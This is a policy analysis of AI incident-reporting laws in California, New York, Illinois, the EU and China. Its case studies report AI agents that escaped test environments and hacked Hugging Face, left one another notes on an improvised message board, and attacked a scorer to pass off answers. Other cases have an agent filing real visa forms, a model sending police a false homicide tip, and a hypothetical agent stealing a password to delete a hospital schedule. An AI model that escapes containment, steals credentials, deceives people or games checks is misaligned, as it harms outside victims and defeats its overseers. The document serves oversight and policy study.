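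British ministers therefore have more legal power over a private company than CISA does. But they can use it only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and Wasil and colleagues want governments to step in before a system has done any visible harm. To act that early, ministers would need convincing evidence of what a model was about to do. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and might supply it, but in 2024, when Wasil and colleagues wrote, companies gave the institute access voluntarily. A British order would also have little direct effect on a model running in an American data centre. Gruetzemacher cites a 2026 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of gaps in the government's approach to loss of control over AI.

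### Doubts about special plans

Sceptics can fairly object that nobody can rehearse for an event that experts cannot define. RAND found no agreement on which capabilities would lead to loss of control. Wasil and colleagues say the particular takeover scenario they describe is quite unlikely. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", because officials who hear minor faults described as loss of control may ignore a real warning.

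Wasil and colleagues reply that governments already plan for terrorism and pandemics without knowing what form the next one will take, and that a threat need only be plausible to justify preparation. This argument works well for measures that would help in many scenarios, such as a hotline, a contact list or a drill, but it is much weaker for nationalising an industry, which would make sense only if one particular scenario were imminent.

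Emergency powers can do harm. An official could close a data centre by mistake or for political reasons, and powers created for rare dangers may become routine. American presidents declared 71 national emergencies between 1976 and late 2025. Egan and colleagues note that critics accuse agencies of using fast-track rules to push through controversial measures, but argue that planning lets a government choose narrower measures, whereas officials surprised by a disaster are more likely to impose sweeping ones. This is a persuasive argument for planning, but it doesn't settle whether Congress should grant new powers. Those would need at least an expiry date, written conditions for their use and quick review by a court.

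Some sceptics would spend the money on general disaster capacity. A crew restoring electricity needs the same skills whether a storm, a hacker or an AI system caused the failure. Much of Gruetzemacher's own resilience programme, such as backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine, would help in almost any disaster. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's 2023 review of national preparedness found significant gaps in planning, training, exercises and coordination, which extra money could help close.

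General capacity should probably get most of the money, but a small amount of AI expertise is still needed. Emergency crews can deal with the effects of a failing model without knowing which model it is, who can withdraw it or whether an earlier version is safe, but stopping the failure requires that knowledge. In the benefits example, extra phone staff could shorten the queues but not stop the wrong answers.

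## Incident reporting becomes law (2025–2026)

Often only the developer knows how to stop a failing AI model. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

Besides information sharing and formal reporting, NIST's workshop slides of May 2026 cover incident response. The state laws treat the three very differently.

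| Activity | When it happens | Who takes part | What the state laws require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | All the time | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in every direction | Nothing between companies |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, by a deadline | Usually a company telling an authority | A report of every "critical safety incident" |
| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies an incident | The company's own teams and the people affected | A published framework, which the largest developers write for themselves and must follow |

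A developer's duty to respond to incidents depends on what it has promised. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The state can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow its framework. A developer that promised to withdraw a faulty model within an hour would therefore risk a penalty if it took two hours. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise only to act appropriately.

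### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat its main definitions almost word for word. All three apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

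A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

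A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

These definitions leave out many harmful incidents. The theft of a frontier model would not trigger a report until somebody got hurt. An agent acting on its own could do $900 million of damage without reaching the property threshold. The city's benefits assistant falls well outside the laws, since wrong refusals cost people money but rarely injure them. CalMatters (2025) notes that SB 53 does not apply to systems that governments use to profile or score people in ways that can lead to a denial of services.

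The computing threshold is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer that built an equally capable model with less computing would not have to report anything. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The department uses its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page to invite public comment on who should count as a frontier developer.

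### Deadlines and penalties in three states

The definitions match, but the deadlines do not. The New York deadlines are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
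| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
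| First annual summary by the agency | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 | Due by 1 January 2029 |

The Illinois column is based on the bill the state Senate passed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same reporting procedure in the signed act, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the same 72-hour deadline.

All frontier developers must report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face penalties for failing to do so. For any of these companies, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. By comparison, NHTSA's maximum penalty for failing to file crash reports is about $139 million.

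The states ask for a brief report giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. They do not ask whether the model is still running, what the developer has done to contain the fault or who else might be affected. A developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to. A form this brief would make an omission like Cruise's even easier.

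New York and Illinois also require large developers to give the state the names and contact details of three people who will answer its inquiries. A current list is more useful in an emergency and could save hours, since officials and companies spent much of CISA's first AI exercise working out whom to call. However, neither law requires those contacts to answer at night, whereas California requires driverless taxi companies to answer a firefighter's call within 30 seconds.

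### The EU and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes two reporting duties. One applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines by their use. The other applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. China has no law dedicated to frontier models, but its cybersecurity and generative AI rules both require reports.

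| Rule | Who must report, and what | To whom | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Each member state sets its own |
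| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk: serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China's national cybersecurity incident reporting measures (in force since November 2025) | Network operators: incidents rated "relatively major" or worse, including those caused by faulty software | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Under the Cybersecurity Law, and heavier for late, false or concealed reports |
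| China's interim measures for generative AI (2023) | Service providers: illegal content, and users who break the law with the service | The relevant authorities | None specified | Under existing laws |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, defines "undue delay" with specific deadlines. Developers that sign it commit to reporting within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. The Code counts the theft of a model's weights as a security breach even if nobody gets hurt. The American definitions leave out such thefts, which is their largest gap.

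Article 73 is the only one of these AI rules that would clearly apply to a benefits assistant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people qualify for public assistance, and a breach of fundamental rights counts as a serious incident. Once an incident is reported, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the Article 73 duty applies to almost nothing in practice. The postponement does not cover developers of general-purpose models.

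### A hospital loses its schedule

An invented case shows how the reporting deadlines work. A hospital in California schedules surgery with an AI agent bought from a software supplier. The supplier built the agent on a frontier model also used in New York and Illinois. At 2 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the agent acts on a standing instruction to remove duplicate bookings. The agent lacks permission to delete records, so it takes an administrator's password from a file and deletes the whole schedule. In the confusion that morning, a patient with a compressed spinal cord waits nine hours for surgery and permanently loses the use of one leg.

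The hospital phones its supplier on Monday. The supplier spends two days reading the logs and sends them to the developer at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. At 4 p.m. on Thursday, the hospital's doctors conclude that the delay caused the injury, and the hospital tells the developer. If the event qualifies, the state reporting deadlines start running at that moment.

| Deadline | Who reports | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
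| Friday 5 March, 4 p.m., if other patients are in imminent danger | Developer | A suitable authority, which the developer has to identify |
| Sunday 7 March, 4 p.m. | Developer | New York's new office; Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Tuesday 9 March | Hospital, under California's separate health law | California Department of Public Health |
| Friday 19 March | Developer | Cal OES |

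California's emergency office, Cal OES, could learn of the incident 12 days after New York and Illinois, even though the patient was hurt in California. California could fix this by adopting the 72-hour deadline, or Cal OES could arrange for the other states to forward their reports to it.

A larger problem is that the developer already knew on Wednesday that its model had used a stolen password to break its limits, but had no duty to tell anyone. Under the state definitions, loss of control is a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or injury. The 24-hour rule would not have applied either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk. If the surgeons had found an operating theatre in time, the developer would never have had to report the event.

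Even on Thursday, the developer could argue that the event did not qualify, because none of the three laws defines "loss of control". The developer's lawyers might say that the hospital could have switched the agent off at any time, that the supplier was careless with passwords, and that the wait caused the injury, not the model. The hospital's lawyers could reasonably answer that an agent that steals a password is out of control by any ordinary meaning. The text of the laws does not settle the dispute, and the developer is the first to decide whether the event qualifies.

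In an EU country, the supplier would probably not have to report even after the postponed duties begin, because the list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary scheduling. If the developer followed the Code of Practice, it would have until Thursday 18 March to tell the AI Office, because the deadline would be counted from when it learned that its model was involved. In China, the hospital itself would have to report within hours of finding the schedule gone if the outage was serious enough, even if it did not know that AI was responsible.

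That difference matters more than the number of hours. China requires the organisation that sees the harm to report first, while the American laws require the first report from the developer, which may be the last to find out. A developer's report should explain more about the cause, but the three state laws do not require a hospital or a software supplier to tell the developer anything. A hospital that wants the reporting deadlines to start running promptly should include a duty to pass on logs in its contract with the supplier.

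### What the agencies have received

California is the only one of the three states already taking reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents. The page gives no count of reports, and Cal OES does not appear to have published one elsewhere. Reports may have been filed without the public knowing, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests.

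In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law. The public learned of the hack from OpenAI and outside investigators.

The Institute for Law & AI checked the hack against the four kinds of incident and reached nearly the same conclusion. It found that three did not apply and that the fourth, deception of the developer, was possible but doubtful. The institute called the catastrophic-risk threshold "an exceptionally high bar" for a basic, light duty to report. That criticism is fair, because a threshold of 50 deaths might suit a law that let the state shut a company down, but these laws require only a few paragraphs, which the state keeps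 confidential.

Calls to widen SB 53 soon followed. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, thought Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader bill two years earlier (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of that bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

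Cal OES must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public, so a report from a nurse who noticed the hospital's problem on Monday could go unread. The office may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. New York's office has similar discretion and must consider telling the state's Attorney General. None of the reporting provisions gives the receiving agency power to stop a model or requires it to warn anyone.

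The agencies also receive information before anything goes wrong. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. California protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, and lets them use an existing whistleblower hotline. This partly provides the hotline that Wasil and colleagues wanted for worried engineers, although the legal protection covers a fairly narrow group of staff.

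Cal OES's first annual summary will be anonymous and aggregated. With so few frontier developers, even a count and a one-line description could reveal which company was involved, so the office may publish very little. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out laws like SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They also say the state will need to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and relies on the government to check them, which is difficult if the government hears only about deaths and injuries.

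### Sharing among developers

Developers have a separate channel for warning one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has a mandate to set up secure information sharing among its members. According to NIST's workshop slides, its members share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, such as a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data;
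- threats, such as the methods attackers use to reach a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. In the hospital case, the developer could tell its rivals on Wednesday that its model had taken a password from a file to get past a permission check. They could test their own models for the same behaviour within hours, without waiting to learn whether any patient had been harmed. The main advantage of sharing over reporting is that engineers can act on a weakness whether or not it meets a legal definition. But hospitals are not members, so the forum would not warn the organisations most at risk, and little public evidence shows how much its members share.

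Reporting laws can also unintentionally discourage developers from warning each other. Suppose the developer's Wednesday message mentioned a risk to patients. New York's Attorney General might later cite it as proof that the company had grounds by Wednesday to believe an incident had occurred, which would move its deadline from Sunday to Saturday. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell the engineers to send nothing until the legal team had finished. The slides warn against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting duties. Legislators could address this by stating that a technical warning to other developers does not start the reporting period.

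### Near-misses and candour

According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the AI governance think tank GovAI has proposed extending reporting rules to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. A near-miss rule would have covered the password theft on Wednesday. It would also have covered the same theft at a hospital where the backup worked and nobody was harmed. Such cases may be far more common and just as informative. Hoefer writes that near-misses can show "what nearly fails repeatedly".

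Agents carry out so many actions that a rule covering every blocked attempt to exceed a permission would overwhelm a small state office with reports. A workable rule could require a prompt report when an agent gets past a control and a monthly count of failed attempts. NHTSA already divides its reporting requirements for driverless car crashes in a similar way.

Candour is harder to obtain, because a good report describes what failed, when the company noticed and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. The state laws keep reports from the public but don't prevent officials from using them against the company. The arrangement is most awkward in Illinois, where the developer must report directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue it under the act.

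American pilots send confidential reports of close calls to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their names. The regulator waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. AI legislators could likewise protect prompt reports of near-misses while leaving companies fully liable for incidents that injure people. China's cybersecurity rules offer a broader incentive by letting officials reduce or waive punishment for an operator that took reasonable precautions, limited the harm and reported on time.

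Leniency would not help with incidents that a company fails to notice. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. When detection takes two months, the difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline is minor. Laws that count the deadline from discovery can even reward a company for not looking, unless they also require it to monitor its models. California, New York and Illinois require monitoring only indirectly, through the developer's own framework. As a further check, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first such requirement in the United States.

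### Reports and the work of responding

According to the workshop slides, governments should not assume that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The hospital case shows why. Suppose 30 other hospitals use the same agent, and the fault strikes one of them every two days on average. If the developer did nothing between receiving the logs on 3 March and California's deadline on 19 March, about eight more hospitals would lose their schedules. Under New York's deadline, the number would be about two, assuming someone there acted at once. If the developer removed the agent's ability to delete records, and did so within an hour of reading the logs, the number would almost certainly be zero.

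So the developer's containment plan matters much more than the state's deadline. A report can still help if the developer is slow or doesn't know which hospitals its suppliers serve. Cal OES could forward the report to the Department of Public Health, which licenses California's hospitals and could warn them all the same day. The law permits this but does not require it. Cal OES and its counterparts should decide in advance which agency would warn each kind of victim, because an official reading a first report will not have time to work it out.

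Some companies object that overlapping duties take people away from the response. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, says New York's act creates another unique state standard, despite its closer alignment with California's. This worry seems overstated for the reports themselves. All three states require nearly the same few facts, so one page could serve for all of them, and a developer can correct it later. The slides caution against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, but a first report this short needs little analysis beyond deciding whether the event must be reported.

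That decision takes most of the time. Engineers who should be fixing the agent may have to explain to lawyers whether it was out of control, whether it deceived anyone and when the company first had reason to believe so. A lower and simpler threshold, such as any case in which an agent bypassed a security control in a live system, would produce more reports but much less argument over each one. A developer can also reduce the burden by sending every agency the same written account.

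The state laws allow for a single federal report. Each lets a developer meet its reporting duty through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy at the same time, and Illinois would accept only a federal scheme that also required independent audits. A developer that chose this route would break state law if it then failed to follow the federal document, even if that document was voluntary guidance.

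## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026

The hack of Hugging Face, which fell below California's reporting threshold, was one of several such incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into the systems of real organisations. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened.

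The companies were training these agents or testing their capabilities, often with safeguards switched off, and none of the agents was working for a customer. Nobody had told the agents to act on outside systems, so most of these events would probably count as control incidents, a category that federal guidance created in October.

A company can be slow to notice an incident, tell the people affected, or repair the damage and its cause. The state reporting laws set a deadline only for telling officials, not for noticing an incident or warning the people affected.

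### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble, although its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI traces the problem to training runs in the spring. Agents that could not finish a task began leaving one another notes on a shared internal server, which became an improvised message board.

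| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept their access to the server |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, saved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials |
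| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the on-call staff already knew that agents were using the server to communicate and to move around the network. With a written rule for stopping a test, like the switch-off rule for the city's benefits assistant, they would not have had to make a difficult judgement. All three alerts came at a weekend, when senior people are usually harder to reach.

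OpenAI responded much better on 5 July. It contained the problem the same day, kept the evidence, and told the maker of the server software about the flaw on 6 July. But staff had repaired the server without dealing with the agents' behaviour, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Within about a day agents had regained internet access, and they soon had a new way of leaving notes.

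Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also took credentials and copied four private code repositories, and OpenAI did not know they were doing any of this.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face noticed the attack long before OpenAI did. It used AI software to sort its security alerts, and it ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It could have acted sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that several security tools had raised alerts, but these were not ranked high enough for anyone to see the whole attack while it was happening.

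Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It could not say whose agents were responsible.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. With this model, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It advises other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before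 an incident, which would also let them analyse logs without sending stolen credentials outside the organisation.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed its own data. On 20 July, while following up the previous day's alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

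Each company therefore held half of the evidence. If they had shared it on 17 July, they might have made the connection up to three days sooner, depending on how far Hugging Face had got by then. The tests continued in the meantime. CISA's playbook makes the agency responsible for comparing reports from different victims, but in this case the two companies made the connection themselves.

OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July and promised to notify the owners of other services whose accounts its agents had used, including four accounts connected with the Hugging Face attack. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work on the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. Six days after the family was supposedly shut down, staff found another version still running. A company that wants to withdraw a model quickly needs an up-to-date list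 of every copy.

Hugging Face kept correcting its account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, later changed the stated length of the attack, and on 30 July corrected its description of the part third parties played. Its approach is a good model for incident reports, because the first notice came early and admitted what the company did not yet know.

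OpenAI has since written stricter rules for its own staff. Software now monitors the reasoning that models write as they work, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

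The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under it, staff would have had to pause on 27 June, because agents were scanning the network and the alert could not have been called false. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC. With two delays of 30 minutes, the pause would have come by about 13:00, well before agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from an internal store at 14:43. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

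### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed at the time. When Anthropic disclosed the incidents at the end of July, it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations, PBS reported.

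Two later disclosures involved no break-in. In the first, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer recounts. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

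The department had processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself, and the White House's new AI task force responded by telling developers to report such behaviour immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The gap between May and August is the most instructive part, because Anthropic could have repaired the practice form and prevented the later applications if it had caught the first one within a few weeks.

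In the second case, a model posed as someone with knowledge of an unsolved murder and sent a tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the tip to 18 July, citing a local television station. Anthropic detected the tip in late September. It notified the police on 7 October and told them it would publish an account two days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

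*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met the company's representatives and criticised the delay. The tip does not seem to have diverted any detectives, but it sat in a police system for 81 days before anyone there knew it was false. A tip like that could send officers to an innocent person's door.

Anthropic's July review evidently missed the false tip, which a model had sent only days earlier. Perhaps the review did not cover that test, or perhaps reviewers were looking for hacking. A model that fills in a public form is using the website as any visitor could, so a tool that checks for stolen passwords or unusual network traffic may find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, a monitor needs information that the form was supposed to be a practice copy.

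### The three intervals

| Case | From event to detection | From detection to notification | From notification to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days from the break-in to OpenAI's alert; Hugging Face noticed within about a day | 1 day to tell Hugging Face, 2 to tell the public | Hugging Face had already made its main repairs; OpenAI stopped using the research model after 5 days |
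| Visa applications | At most about five months for the one in May, and ten weeks for those in August | Unclear; complete by early October | At most two months |
| Philadelphia tip | About ten weeks | One to two weeks | At most two months |

The last figure for each of Anthropic's cases is an upper limit. EconoTimes reported on 5 December that the company had revised its testing process, but it may have done so much earlier. Part of the repair also took no time, because the police could disregard the tip as soon as they knew where it came from.

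Where the dates are known, most of the delay was in detecting the incident. Detection took eight of the nine days between the break-in and OpenAI's call to Hugging Face, and about ten of the eleven and a half weeks in the Philadelphia case. Even if Anthropic had phoned within an hour of finding the tip, the police would not have heard about it until late September.

The detection figure for OpenAI makes the company look faster than it was. The alert of 19 July concerned new activity inside OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI took almost eight weeks from the first sighting of the message board in May to understand what its agents were doing.

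### A government institute as the operator

In July, the UK AI Security Institute was running a cybersecurity test with agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge of it, according to a letter to Anthropic from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Casar). The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August.

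The reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois do not fit this case well because they place duties on the developer. Here the developer was not running the test, and the institute had the logs and the power to stop it. The institute might also have to tell British ministers that a model is dangerous. For that reason, its openness about its own failure is reassuring, and someone else should be able to check its account.

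### Monitoring, contacts and definitions

Monitoring was the clearest failure. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they were testing. He attributed this to the volume of data. Some automation is unavoidable, because people cannot read 141,000 test runs as they happen. But OpenAI's record suggests that more alerts alone would not have been enough. Its tools raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and the people who responded either did not see what the alarms had in common or did not pass it on.

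Some security specialists think the companies overstate how new these incidents are. Jake Williams, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the OpenAI incident a control failure, because a model that could do these things "was not fully contained in a sandbox". Similarly, noze blames much of the damage at Hugging Face on ordinary configuration errors. Better isolation would have prevented the break-in whatever the agents were trying to do, but it would not have helped with the visa form if the test needed internet access.

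OpenAI could reach Hugging Face at once because it was a customer, but Anthropic struggled to reach one of its three victims. An agent with internet access can affect almost anyone, so a developer cannot gather contact details for every potential victim in advance. It could at least agree with CISA and similar agencies abroad on a way to pass urgent warnings to organisations that do not answer email.

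The companies also had no agreed category for the incidents. OpenAI concluded that agents can behave in ways that do not fit neatly into either "safety" or "security" incidents, so it is writing a protocol that sets out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The city's plan for its benefits assistant covered several of these points in one paragraph.

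Several parts of the response worked well. Hugging Face contained the attack and repaired its systems without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's responders preserved the files that later revealed the connection. One company's public disclosure led another to search its own records, and the search produced results within days. No reporting law required that search, and a confidential report to a state office might not have prompted it.

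### Who should investigate

Within days, AI executives demanded more detail from OpenAI, which promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune (2026)). The 37-page report appeared a month later and omitted the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini (2026)). An outside engineer would want those instructions to judge how far the test itself encouraged the behaviour.

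OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, for an independent analysis. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor wrote it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked on site and unpaid, Breached.Company reports, and had about 1,300 agent transcripts to study.

The outside investigators disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI held that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as honest work. About 700 agents took part. Storing the answers more securely would address the motive OpenAI described, but addressing the one the investigators found would require a scorer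 that is harder to fool.

According to Johnson, critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits, and ask why they do not use established incident response firms. This is only partly right about OpenAI, which also hired CrowdStrike, a large security company, to check its main findings. A security firm can trace which machines an intruder reached, while researchers at a non-profit such as METR can read an agent's reasoning and work out why it accessed them.

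The review's limited scope is a better reason for concern. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the May notes, the 27 June decision to let the test continue, and the response after 19 July. METR and Redwood could therefore explain the agents' conduct in detail, but their remit excluded the company's most questionable decisions, which OpenAI is reviewing itself.

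On 10 August, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its test environments before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In a follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Casar), they said the company's reply had not addressed the question, and asked again. They also asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training or deployments until METR finished reviewing its incidents, as OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run while checking its safeguards.

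A new bill would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks. Egan and colleagues had proposed a similar review board in 2025. In the OpenAI case, such a body's most valuable power would have been choosing which weeks to examine. It would still need people who can interpret agents' reasoning, and few of them work outside the companies and the non-profits that the critics distrust. The body would answer most of the criticism if it hired METR's researchers as advisers while officials set the scope and published the result.

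### From tests to public use

The tests differed from ordinary use in ways that made trouble more likely. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, given some agents far more time to reason than its customers get, and set tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

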